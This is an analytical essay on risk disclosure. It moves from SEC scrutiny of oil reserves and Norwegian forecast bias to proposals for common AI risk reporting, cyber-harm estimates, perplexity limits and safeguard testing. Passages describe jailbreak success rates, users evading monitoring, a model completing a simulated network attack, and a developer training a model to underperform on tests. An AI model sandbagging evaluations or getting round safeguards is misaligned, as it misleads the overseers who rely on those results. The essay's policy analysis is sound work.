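Clayton Williams Energy, an oil producer in Midland, Texas, received one of these letters in September 2015. It concerned the company's proved undeveloped reserves, most of which could be reached only by drilling new wells. The company had told investors that it expected to develop about 37.5 percent of them in 2014, at a cost of $221 million. It developed 6.7 percent, for $47 million. The SEC (2015) asked why it had fallen short, and how many wells it had scheduled and drilled in each recent year.

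Clayton Williams Energy (2015) supplied the numbers in October, and its next annual report completed those for 2015:

| Year | Undeveloped locations scheduled | Drilled |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 80 | 40 |
| 2013 | 26 | 18 |
| 2014 | 83 | 7 |
| 2015 | 36 | 9 |

The company explained that its drilling plans changed constantly. In 2014 it had spent most of its money on locations it had not yet classified as proved, because it was still finding out how far two new fields extended. Then oil prices collapsed and it suspended drilling.

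In December the SEC (2015) pointed out that the company had classified 14.4 million barrels as proved undeveloped in 2010 and had since removed 4.1 million of them without developing them. The staff wrote that developing 72 percent did not appear to comply with the rule, and quoted the definition of reasonable certainty, with its 90 percent test. They asked how the company would develop the reserves it was about to report for 2015, and whether its directors knew that the estimates included wells it had already postponed.

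In March 2016 Clayton Williams Energy (2016) objected that the staff were judging the 2010 figure "solely by hindsight". The objection is reasonable for the 72 percent alone, because that figure is a share of barrels while the rule's 90 percent is a probability, so one shortfall proves little. But the drilling record is harder to excuse, since the company missed its schedule four years running and drilled only a third of the wells it had planned. The company had also warned in its October letter that another 1.35 million barrels from 2010 would probably go undrilled, which would reduce the 72 percent to roughly 62.

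The company changed its disclosure anyway. It drafted a passage for its annual report that compared the wells it had scheduled with the wells it had drilled and explained the gap. It also had its board review that comparison. The staff read the draft and telephoned with further comments. Three days later, Clayton Williams Energy (2016) filed a version that subtracted the $35.4 million cost of abandoning old wells from the headline value of its reserves. The company also added detail about what would happen if prices fell further.

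The report showed that proved undeveloped reserves fell from 33.2 million barrels to 10.3 million in a year. Lower prices removed 20.0 million and the five-year limit on undrilled locations removed 9.6 million, while better results from existing wells added 8.0 million. Drilling and new locations account for the rest of the change. Most of the fall would have happened without the SEC, because oil prices had dropped so much. The SEC staff's influence is clearest in what the company told its investors and its board.

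In May the SEC (2016) also questioned why the company expected to develop its remaining locations for about $13.30 a barrel when it had spent $20.59 a barrel in 2015. Clayton Williams Energy (2016) replied that the 2015 figure included wells in a more expensive field, and that suppliers' bids had cut the cost of a typical new well from $8.5 million to $5.9 million. The SEC staff could ask this because the company had published both its plan and its past costs.

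Independent evaluation had not prevented the missed schedules. For the 2015 figures, two outside firms evaluated almost 99 percent of the company's proved reserves, more than Canada would have required. One of their reports, Ryder Scott's *Estimated Future Reserves and Income Attributable to Certain Leasehold and Royalty Interests* (2016), carries the signature, seal and licence number of a named engineer. But the company's own finance staff assessed whether it would drill its wells within five years. The outside engineers also started from the company's database and generally did not verify its data. Where they disagreed with the company's interpretation, however, the company adopted theirs.

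### How Norwegian forecasts turned out

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Norway, where companies must send the petroleum regulator a forecast of low, average and high production for each year when they decide to develop a field. The regulator publishes each field's actual production but keeps the forecasts confidential. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues obtained access to them for *Production Forecasting* (2020), which compares forecasts with actual production for 56 oil fields approved between 1995 and 2017.

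For the main test, Bratvold and colleagues added up each field's first four years of production. If a field started late, they shifted its forecast to the year production began, so that the delay would not count as a forecasting error. They excluded fields for which companies had given no range or had entered the same number three times, which left 32 fields.

| Actual production | Share of fields if forecasts were sound | Share of the 32 fields |
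|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate (P90) | 10% | 59% |
| Within the range from P90 to P10 | 80% | 31% |
| Above the high estimate (P10) | 10% | 10% |

The high estimates were about right, but the low estimates were too high for more than half of the fields. About 30 percent of fields produced less than half the average forecast.

Part of this result may come from the method. The researchers calculated each four-year range by adding the yearly variances, which assumes that the forecast errors in different years are independent. But a field that falls short of its forecast in the first year will often fall short in the second. If the errors in four similarly uncertain years were perfectly correlated, the correct range would be about twice as wide, and more fields would have landed inside it. The researchers also had to assume that companies meant their low and high figures as 10 and 90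 percent levels, because the early guidelines did not specify the levels.

Neither problem explains why 27 of the 32 fields fell short of the middle forecast. If the fields were independent and each was equally likely to beat or miss that forecast, the chance of 27 or more misses would be about 1 in 18,000. The bias was similar in small and large fields. The title of a later study of 71 Norwegian fields, *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias*, suggests that other features of the fields don't explain it either.

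Forecasters did not improve either. The typical shortfall shrank between 1996 and 2008, then grew back to its 1996 size by 2017. Over the same period, the number of papers published each year on probabilistic production forecasting grew more than sixfold. Forecasts were more optimistic when oil was cheap, and Bratvold and colleagues suspect that some companies inflated them to get marginal projects approved. That is plausible, but a correlation between two slowly moving averages is not enough to establish it.

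These production forecasts differ from the reserves figures that investors see. A field can start slowly and still yield its expected total. From the sixth year onwards, the Norwegian fields produced more on average than their owners had forecast, though many needed extra wells and spending to do so. *BAD NEWS* (Carstens, 2021) reports a smaller study of reserves themselves, in which the consultant Anders Wittemann checked about 40 Norwegian fields that had started producing since 2010. On average, the companies' estimates when they submitted their development plans were almost 20 percent higher than their estimates after production began. So the bias extends to total quantities, though it looks milder there than in the first four years of production.

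Both studies test forecasts for whole projects rather than the cautious "proved" category, so they don't show how often proved reserves fall short. They do show that engineers asked for a 90 percent level don't always provide one.

### The shale write-downs

Clayton Williams was one of many American companies that had counted wells they never drilled. The 2008 rules let companies claim proved reserves farther from existing wells, which suited shale, where oil-bearing rock can extend for many miles. Reported reserves then rose by 67 percent, according to an article cited in the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Energy companies facing scrutiny over undrilled reserves and resources estimates* (2016). After oil fell from over $100 a barrel to less than $50, Bloomberg counted 59 companies that had together removed more than 9.2 billion barrels, over 20 percent of their inventories.

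SEC staff looked for drilling plans that had never been realistic by checking whether a company developed an average of about 20 percent of its undeveloped reserves each year. Suppose a company adds 10 million barrels every year and drills each batch in its fifth year, the last year allowed. It always holds 50 million barrels and develops 10 million of them a year, which is 20 percent. If it drills any sooner, the percentage is higher. A fast-growing company can honestly fall below 20 percent for a while because most of its locations are new. But one company that received a letter had averaged 4 percent over three years. At that pace, it would need 25 years to drill the reserves it had already counted. Another kept undrilled gas on its books although its chief executive had said that "under almost no scenario" would it resume drilling for gas.

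In October 2016 Norton Rose Fulbright thought it increasingly likely that the SEC would take companies to court over the five-year limit. Some producers objected to the limit itself. Continental Resources, a large shale company, petitioned the SEC to extend it to ten years or adopt the industry's more flexible standard.

A fall in the prescribed price also removes oil from the US figures, so not all of the 9.2 billion barrels are evidence of bad estimates. At Clayton Williams, lower prices accounted for about two-thirds of the downward revisions to undeveloped reserves in 2015. The rest came from the five-year limit, but low prices contributed to these too, by leaving the company with less money for drilling.

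### Visible errors or weak figures?

Judging by this record, common definitions may expose errors without making estimators more accurate. The SEC's staff found the problem at Clayton Williams by comparing consecutive annual reports, which they could do because "proved undeveloped" meant the same thing in each. Bratvold and colleagues could test 32 fields together because Norway asks every company for the same three figures.

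Exposing an error achieves little if nobody looks at it or acts on it. Norway's regulator had both the forecasts and the results for more than twenty years before anyone published a comparison, and the forecasts did not improve. The American letters had more effect, at least on disclosure, because they were public and the company had to answer them. Norway's records may still help improve accuracy. *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (2022) examined whether past results could be used to correct new forecasts, which requires records of both past forecasts and their results.

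A harsher reading is that the figures are weak however reserves are defined. Companies pay the evaluators who check their figures, even in Canada, and an evaluator who is too strict may lose the client. The figures are also a poor guide to the future for investors if a company can lose two-thirds of its undeveloped reserves in a year, mostly because of prices.

Canada's rules partly address the complaint about payment. An evaluator there could lose a licence as well as a client, and a company can't dismiss an evaluator without its board asking about disputes. This should help, but neither the Norwegian studies nor the American letters compare independent estimates with in-house ones, so we don't know how much. The complaint about prices is weaker. Every American company uses the same price formula, so a fall in oil prices doesn't make one company look more careful than another, and Clayton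 Williams reported the effect of prices separately from the effect of drilling results.

The evidence fits the milder reading better. Estimators were still too optimistic under detailed guidelines, and outside engineers did not stop a company from counting wells it would not drill. But the rules made it possible for other people to notice these problems.

Checkers could notice these errors only because new production and drilling data kept arriving. When a single field produces less than its low estimate, nobody can tell whether the forecaster was overconfident or unlucky. It took data from 32 fields, with up to four years of production each, to show that the Norwegian forecasts were biased. The SEC's staff likewise needed several years of drilling results to check Clayton Williams's plans, each of which promised to develop the reserves within five years.

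## Could AI risks be reported in common categories and units?

Oil companies report reserves in barrels, and the law defines which barrels count as proved, but AI developers have no such unit for risk. Researchers have tried to create one by estimating probabilities or expected losses, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested comparing models by how well they predict text.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

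Koessler and colleagues make the main case for stating risk directly. A company that decides in advance how much risk it will accept will find it harder to justify accepting more once a profitable model is ready. It can also divide its safety spending sensibly between risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. And because a risk threshold limits the level of risk without prescribing safeguards, the company can adopt better safeguards as they appear.

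Other industries already use such limits. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A wide gap between two limits might suit AI too, because estimates are often too rough to show whether a risk is above or below a single limit.

That roughness is also the main argument against risk thresholds. Someone also has to decide how to weigh an AI system's harms against its benefits, how much safeguards may cost and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make those decisions.

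They therefore advise companies to set a risk threshold, use it to work out a capability threshold, and rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a regulator will accept an added 0.1 percent chance per year of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and expects 100 serious attempts a year. A model could then be allowed to raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about 1 in 100,000 (0.001 ÷ 100). Experts would judge what a model must be able to do to help attackers that much, and their answer would become the capability threshold.

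This is sensible advice for making decisions, but it doesn't make disclosures comparable if the company publishes only the last step. A reader who learns that the threshold is "can break into a defended corporate network" can't work back to the 0.1 percent or the 100 attempts. Another company might have started from 1 percent and published the same threshold.

### A price for AI-assisted cybercrime

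Anterola and colleagues take the companies' existing capability thresholds and try to translate them into expected harm. They calculate expected harm with and without AI for each type of cyberattack, then adjust the difference for how the developer releases the model:

added harm = release multiplier × (harm with AI − harm without AI)

The multiplier is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. It is below 1 if the developer restricts access, and it can be above 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards and build it into their own tools. In the earlier example, AI raised criminals' takings from $20 million to $45 million a year. If restricted access cut exposure to a tenth, the model's contribution would fall from $25 million to $2.5 million. The multiplier has to apply to the increase because applying it to the $45 million total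 would give $4.5 million, which is less than criminals took without AI.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if open to the public, would add $67.9 billion, or about 14 percent. Phishing, email fraud and common malware account for $49.65 billion of the increase, and more skilled attacks for the other $18.25 billion.

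The authors chose most of these inputs themselves. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack to make the parts add up to the total, so the division isn't independent evidence of where the harm comes from. They cite no source for their release multipliers. The $500 billion estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure in the model rises or falls with it.

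One of their conclusions, however, would hold despite large errors in the estimates. The added harm from public access exceeds their reference level of $1 billion a year even at the bottom of the interval, where the model would add about $13.6 billion. They also assume that AI does not help defenders, but if it prevented three-quarters of the added phishing, fraud and common malware, the increase would still be $30.7 billion. With the $500 billion starting point, the added harm would fall below $1 billion only if the estimated 14 percent increase were too high by a factor of about 68. The estimate is a guess, so an error that large is possible, but it seems unlikely.

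The conclusion about restricted access is much less certain. Limiting access to vetted customers keeps the added harm below $1 billion at the central estimate, but not near the top of the interval.

The $1 billion reference is SB 53's threshold for a single incident, and most of the added harm comes from small crimes, so the $67.9 billion figure is a poor measure of the chance of one catastrophic attack. The formula could give developers a common unit for the cost of everyday cybercrime, but a disclosure about catastrophe would need a separate probability for very large incidents.

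### What experts estimated

Specialists' estimates could replace some of the guesses. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues built nine cyber risk scenarios. They used the Delphi method for one of them, a ransomware attack by a criminal group on a small or medium-sized company. In this method, experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own.

The model breaks the attack into stages, such as getting in, running malicious software and spreading to other machines. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each stage. The ransomware estimates that Anterola and colleagues report multiply to about 8.4 percent, so 1,000 attempts would produce about 84 successes.

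That figure depends heavily on the probabilities of individual stages. Anterola and colleagues varied the chance of spreading between machines from 50 to 80 percent and the chance of getting data out from 70 to 95 percent. With the other stages unchanged, the overall chance of success ranged from about 5 to 12 percent.

An estimate for one attack is also hard to reuse for another. Barrett and colleagues found that AI helped most with gaining access and running malicious software, whereas models in the simulated corporate network struggled most with spreading through it and getting data out. Mythos Preview completed that simulation 60 percent of the time, about seven times the ransomware estimate. Neither number is a measured success rate for real crimes. A developer could choose whichever number suited it unless a common rule specified the scenario and the source of the estimate, much as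 the SEC specifies the oil price.

### A floor that one success can cross

The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber risk doesn't depend on any of the dollar figures. It requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete all 32 steps of the simulated network attack. Earlier results show why they chose this point:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
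|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so it added safeguards and limited access to some capabilities. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any precautions Anthropic took had to have another basis. A common floor would have applied to both models in the same month.

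The floor can't be used to rank the models above it, and the more capable models since April very probably cross it too. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose higher levels, one for finding software flaws without human help and another for breaking into well-defended systems from start to finish. They think AI has already reached the first level for open-source software, where one automated system found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

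The rule also has a statistical safeguard that does no work. Testers calculate an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the model's success rate, and the model crosses the floor if the lower end of the interval is above zero. Anterola and colleagues want this to prevent a single noisy result from deciding the matter. But after one success in *n* attempts, the lower end is

1 − 0.975^(1/*n*),

which is above zero however large *n* is. It is about 0.25 percent for one success in ten and 0.0025 percent for one in a thousand. The lower end equals zero only if the model never succeeds, so the rule amounts to "at least one success".

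The result then depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time in the long run has a 40 percent chance of crossing the floor in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. Fixing the number beforehand stops a developer from ending the test at a convenient moment, but a low number still favours the developer.

The interval would matter if its lower end had to exceed a threshold such as 5 percent. Three successes in ten attempts would then be enough, with a lower end of 6.7 percent, but two would not, with a lower end of 2.5 percent. Mythos Preview would cross this version of the floor and GPT-5.5 would not. Anterola and colleagues avoid such a number because companies could dispute it, whereas the change from no successes to some is clear. That is reasonable, but then "one success in ten attempts" would state the rule more plainly.

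Test results also depend on the computing budget. Performance improved by up to 59 percent when models could process 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. The proposed test uses a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, which makes models comparable, but a model that fails at that budget might succeed for an attacker willing to pay for more.

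### Why there is no biological floor

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons look easier to harmonise than their cyber thresholds, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to a model that gives substantial help to people with limited expertise or resources. But companies could still apply similar wording differently. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. It also said it would probably revise the wording of its higher threshold, which would already cover "many models" if read literally.

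Anterola and colleagues tried to express risk as expected harm instead of in words, but found too little evidence to do so. They divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model supplies knowledge for the early stages. The later stages depend more on equipment and practical skill, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with them. Anterola and colleagues therefore don't estimate the number of attempts or the harm from a successful attack.

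The gap can matter even when multiplying the stages gives a small overall chance of success. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing the first stage from 20 to 80 percent, while the chance of completing all the others remains 1 in 1,000. The overall chance rises only from 0.02 to 0.08 percent, but the expected harm quadruples, and it could be very large if a successful attack killed hundreds of thousands of people.

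The structure can also mislead if it leaves out alternatives. If attackers have three independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A model that included only one of them would give 10 percent.

An estimate with so many missing inputs could have almost any value, so Anterola and colleagues were right not to publish one. In reserves terms, biological risk is more like an undrilled prospect than a producing field. A common form would have to let a developer report that it can't rule out a capability, and could not require a precise probability of attack.

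### AI research as a rate of progress

For automated AI research, which has no single route to harm, Anterola and colleagues choose a measure of AI progress, establish its past trend, and check whether a new model breaks the trend.

Even deciding whether a trend has broken requires judgement. On Anthropic's own capability index, its best models gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later and scored only one point above the line. The answer depends on how far above the line a model must be and whether one exceptional model is enough.

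Outsiders may not have the evidence to decide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave METR's conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers less sensitive indicators: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. If competitors published the same three figures, readers could compare trends, though none is an estimate of harm.

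### Could perplexity be the common unit?

OpenAI's suggestion uses a number that every developer already calculates. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Its logarithm, also known as pretraining loss, is

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token).

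A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40 percent would have a log-perplexity of 0.92, and raising that probability to 50 percent would lower it to 0.69.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. He expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that developers would need safeguards before each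 increase in capability.

Perplexity can reveal a change in the pace of progress. OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from these results that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90, roughly GPT-4o's level, to 0.69 would take almost ten years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one. Anterola and colleagues' test for AI research is meant to detect this kind of break in a trend.

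Comparing two companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one company's system divides the sentence into 12 tokens and the other's divides it into 18, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would reach an unadjusted limit sooner. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the difference, but only if both companies used the same text, and at present each uses its own.

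A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect the improvement from reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to reward models for solving problems and completing tasks. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and arguing that a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

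| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed the same problem over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

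Kaplan warned that a limit might also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan also argued that a developer could stay within the limit by making its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities.

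Kaplan would track loss alongside capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems better because a developer would find it harder to manipulate all four at once. Perplexity is still worth publishing, especially on a shared text that no developer has trained on. But all of these measures describe what models can do or how fast they are improving. A perplexity of 0.69 has no event, severity or period attached, so it can't replace a risk estimate.

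### A one-page form

A common disclosure could combine capability tests with probabilities. The form below borrows two features from reserves reporting: assumptions that every company must use, like the SEC's oil price, and separate axes for two kinds of uncertainty, as in PRMS. The first axis records whether the company's models have a dangerous capability. The second records how likely the models are to contribute to a catastrophe if they have that capability. All the numbers are invented.

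**Part 1. Assumptions for every company**

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Event and severity | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage |
| Period | The 12 months after the reporting date |
| Unit | All the company's models together, including those it uses only internally |
| Baseline | Tools available to the public at the end of 2025 |
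| Safeguards | Only those in operation on the reporting date |
| Attempts | 200 serious cyberattacks and 20 biological or chemical attacks per year |

**Part 2. Company C's estimates**

| Danger | Evidence of the capability | Chance that the models have it | Yearly chance of the event if they do: low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Shown in a standard test | 100% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
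| Biological or chemical weapons | Tests can't rule it out | 40% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Loss of control | Tests have not shown it | 10% | 0.02% | 1% | 2% |

**Part 3. Automated AI research:** progress over the past year was 1.3 times the earlier trend. The company gives no probability.

To estimate the cyber risk, Company C starts from the prescribed 200 attempts. It thinks one attempt in ten gets past its safeguards, and that its models give each of those an added 1-in-10,000 chance of causing the event. The added chance per year is then about

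200 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent.

If companies chose the number of attempts themselves, one might assume 50 and another 800, and they would report 0.05 and 0.8 percent even if their models and safeguards were identical. The prescribed 200 may be wrong, so the result is better for comparing companies than for predicting attacks. Using 200 for every company also treats a little-used model as if it attracted as many attackers as a popular one. This could overstate the little-used model's risk, although determined attackers might well seek out whichever company has the weakest safeguards.

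Company C is 10 percent confident that the true chance is below its low figure and 90 percent confident that it is below its high figure. The cautious estimate is the low one for an oil company but the high one for an AI developer, so the closest equivalent of "proved" reserves would be a ceiling that the developer is 90 percent confident its risk doesn't exceed.

The form uses an average because a median can hide a serious minority view. Suppose nine assessors put the chance at 0.01 percent and the tenth puts it at 5 percent. The median is 0.01 percent, but if the company gives all ten equal weight, it should act on a chance of about 0.5 percent, fifty times as high.

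The two axes let readers see why a risk figure has changed. Multiplying across the row for biological and chemical weapons gives a risk of 0.2 percent a year (0.40 × 0.5 percent). If a new test shows that Company C's models have the capability, the 40 percent becomes 100 percent and the risk rises to 0.5 percent a year, even though the company has learned nothing new about attackers or safeguards. If the company improves its safeguards instead, the figures on the right fall and the 40 percent stays the same.

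### Adding the dangers together

By the same multiplication, Company C's risk is 0.2 percent for cyberattack, 0.2 percent for weapons and 0.1 percent for loss of control. If the dangers are independent, its total risk is about 0.5 percent a year. Readers need the total because several small figures can look more reassuring than they should.

Suppose a company faces four independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance per year. The chance that at least one happens in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent. If regulators would accept no more than 3 percent, the company would be over the limit even though each danger alone is well under it.

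Independence matters less here than it did for the ten oilfields. If no two of the dangers could occur in the same year, the total would be 4 percent, almost the same as if they were independent. It would be much lower only if the dangers tended to occur together, for instance because thieves who stole a model could cause several of them. If all four always occurred together, the total would be 1 percent. A rule to add the entries would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of four at worst, and would give companies no reason to argue for a correlation that suits them. Expected losses can be added whether or not the dangers are connected, provided that nobody counts the same loss twice.

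### False precision and gaming

Regulators who worry that readers will take Company C's figures too literally could replace the figures with fixed bands: below 0.01 percent a year, 0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1, 1 to 10, and above 10. Company C's total would fall in the 0.1 to 1 percent band.

A company with an estimate just above a band's lower limit, such as 1.1 percent, could move into the band below with a small change to one assumption. Publishing the calculation along with the band would make such a change easier to spot.

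A harder version of the objection is that some inputs are little more than guesses, and a standard form would make them look like measurements. This is especially true of loss of control, where Company C's 10 percent is not based on any test. The evidence column should make that clear, and regulators could let companies leave the probability blank when the evidence is as thin as Anterola and colleagues found it to be for biology. But companies would have an incentive to leave it blank too often, so they should at least have to explain what evidence is missing and what they are doing to obtain it.

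Fixed definitions can limit gaming but can't prevent it. If every company must cover the same 12 months, count all its models and run the same test with the same computing budget, none can lower its figure by changing those terms. Companies would then turn to the inputs they still control. They could raise a model's score by training it on tasks that closely resemble the test, or lower the score by training it to do badly on the test while keeping most of its useful abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint about perplexity in a reply to Davidmanheim, who agreed that deliberate manipulation would be easy but thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

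The more that depends on a risk estimate, the greater the pressure to manipulate it. If a figure above 1 percent automatically blocked a release, Company C would have a strong reason to arrive at 0.9 percent. This supports Koessler and colleagues' advice to let risk estimates inform decisions without dictating them. Following that advice wouldn't remove the pressure, since a lower figure would still please customers and regulators. A voluntary form would also penalise openness, because a company that published 0.5 percent would look more dangerous than one that published nothing.

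Safeguard effectiveness is probably the easiest input to exaggerate. If Company C claimed that one attempt in 50 got past its safeguards, rather than one in 10, its cyber figure would fall from 0.2 to 0.04 percent without any change to its models. Anterola and colleagues list the records an auditor would need to check such a claim, including records of how often identity checks accept people they should reject, how often users evade monitoring or get around a model's refusals, and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts.

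## Can a low probability of catastrophe be tested against evidence?

An auditor with the right records could check Company C's claim that one attempt in ten gets past its safeguards. The company's estimate of its total risk, about 0.5 percent a year, is much harder to check, because no later results will correct it the way an oilfield's production eventually corrects a reserves estimate.

### Three thousand quiet years

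Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p*, and the years are comparable and independent. The chance of *n* years in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To set an upper bound on *p*, statisticians find the value at which such a quiet record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is poor for the first few years, so the table uses the exact formula.

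| Years without a catastrophe | 95 percent upper bound on yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer that claims a risk of 1 percent a year would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to support the claim this way, and one that claims 0.1 percent would need about 3,000. Four such years, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT, would rule out only annual risks above 53 percent.

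Pooling developers' records helps less than the larger sample suggests. Ten developers could accumulate 300 developer-years in 30 years, but the resulting bound of 1 percent would apply to the average developer, so a careless developer would get credit for its competitors' caution. The ten records also wouldn't be independent, since developers use similar methods and face the same attackers.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. Suppose a company puts its risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year, a critic puts it at 1 percent, and a regulator thinks each is equally likely to be right. After ten quiet years, the regulator should be about 52 percent confident in the company's figure. A catastrophe in the first year would make the regulator 91 percent confident in the critic's. The company could still say it had been unlucky, and nobody could prove otherwise.

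The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the years are comparable. Developers replace their models several times a year, and Ziosi and colleagues blame the pace of change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus about the risks. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year. The chance of no catastrophe in the first five years would be about 97 percent, yet the risk in the sixth year would be 3.2 percent, more than in the previous five combined. Better safeguards could reduce the risk just as quickly. In either case, the record of old models is weak evidence about the risk from the next one.

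### How often do safeguards fail?

The same formula is far more useful for events that testers can repeat, because collecting enough evidence could take days instead of millennia. If a safeguard blocks all 3,000 independent harmful requests in a test, its developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. Its benchmark, BioTIER, has 542 prompts that PhD-level specialists wrote and sorted into three tiers. For general users, a model should refuse two tiers, which cover the most dangerous knowledge and research details that only verified scientists should have, and answer the third, which covers ordinary biology. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99 percent of the prompts it should refuse.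 Grok 4.7, from xAI, refused 88.5 percent in early October and about 80 percent a month later. SecureBio traced the change to the filters around the model.

These results test one step in the risk argument, the chance that a harmful request gets past the safeguards. They also show how quickly a measured rate can go out of date. A single refusal score also combines failures that differ greatly in seriousness. The top tier covers topics so dangerous that *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces the benchmark, recommends leaving them out of training data, while the tier below contains knowledge that many legitimate researchers need.

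BioTIER's prompts ask for information directly, but a determined attacker would disguise the request. The security company Gray Swan tests models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards in one message or over a longer conversation. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4 and 5.7 percent.

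An average success rate can hide large differences between attackers. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants ever succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8 percent chance, someone who tried 50 times would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So either most participants gave up after a few attempts or some were much more skilled than others. If skill explains the difference, the average understates the danger from an expert.

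Testers also need to know which safeguards are switched on. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full safeguards refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, but an early version rarely refused when the outer filters were disabled. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Testing only the complete system would have produced a perfect score without revealing how much the early version's score depended on the outer filters.

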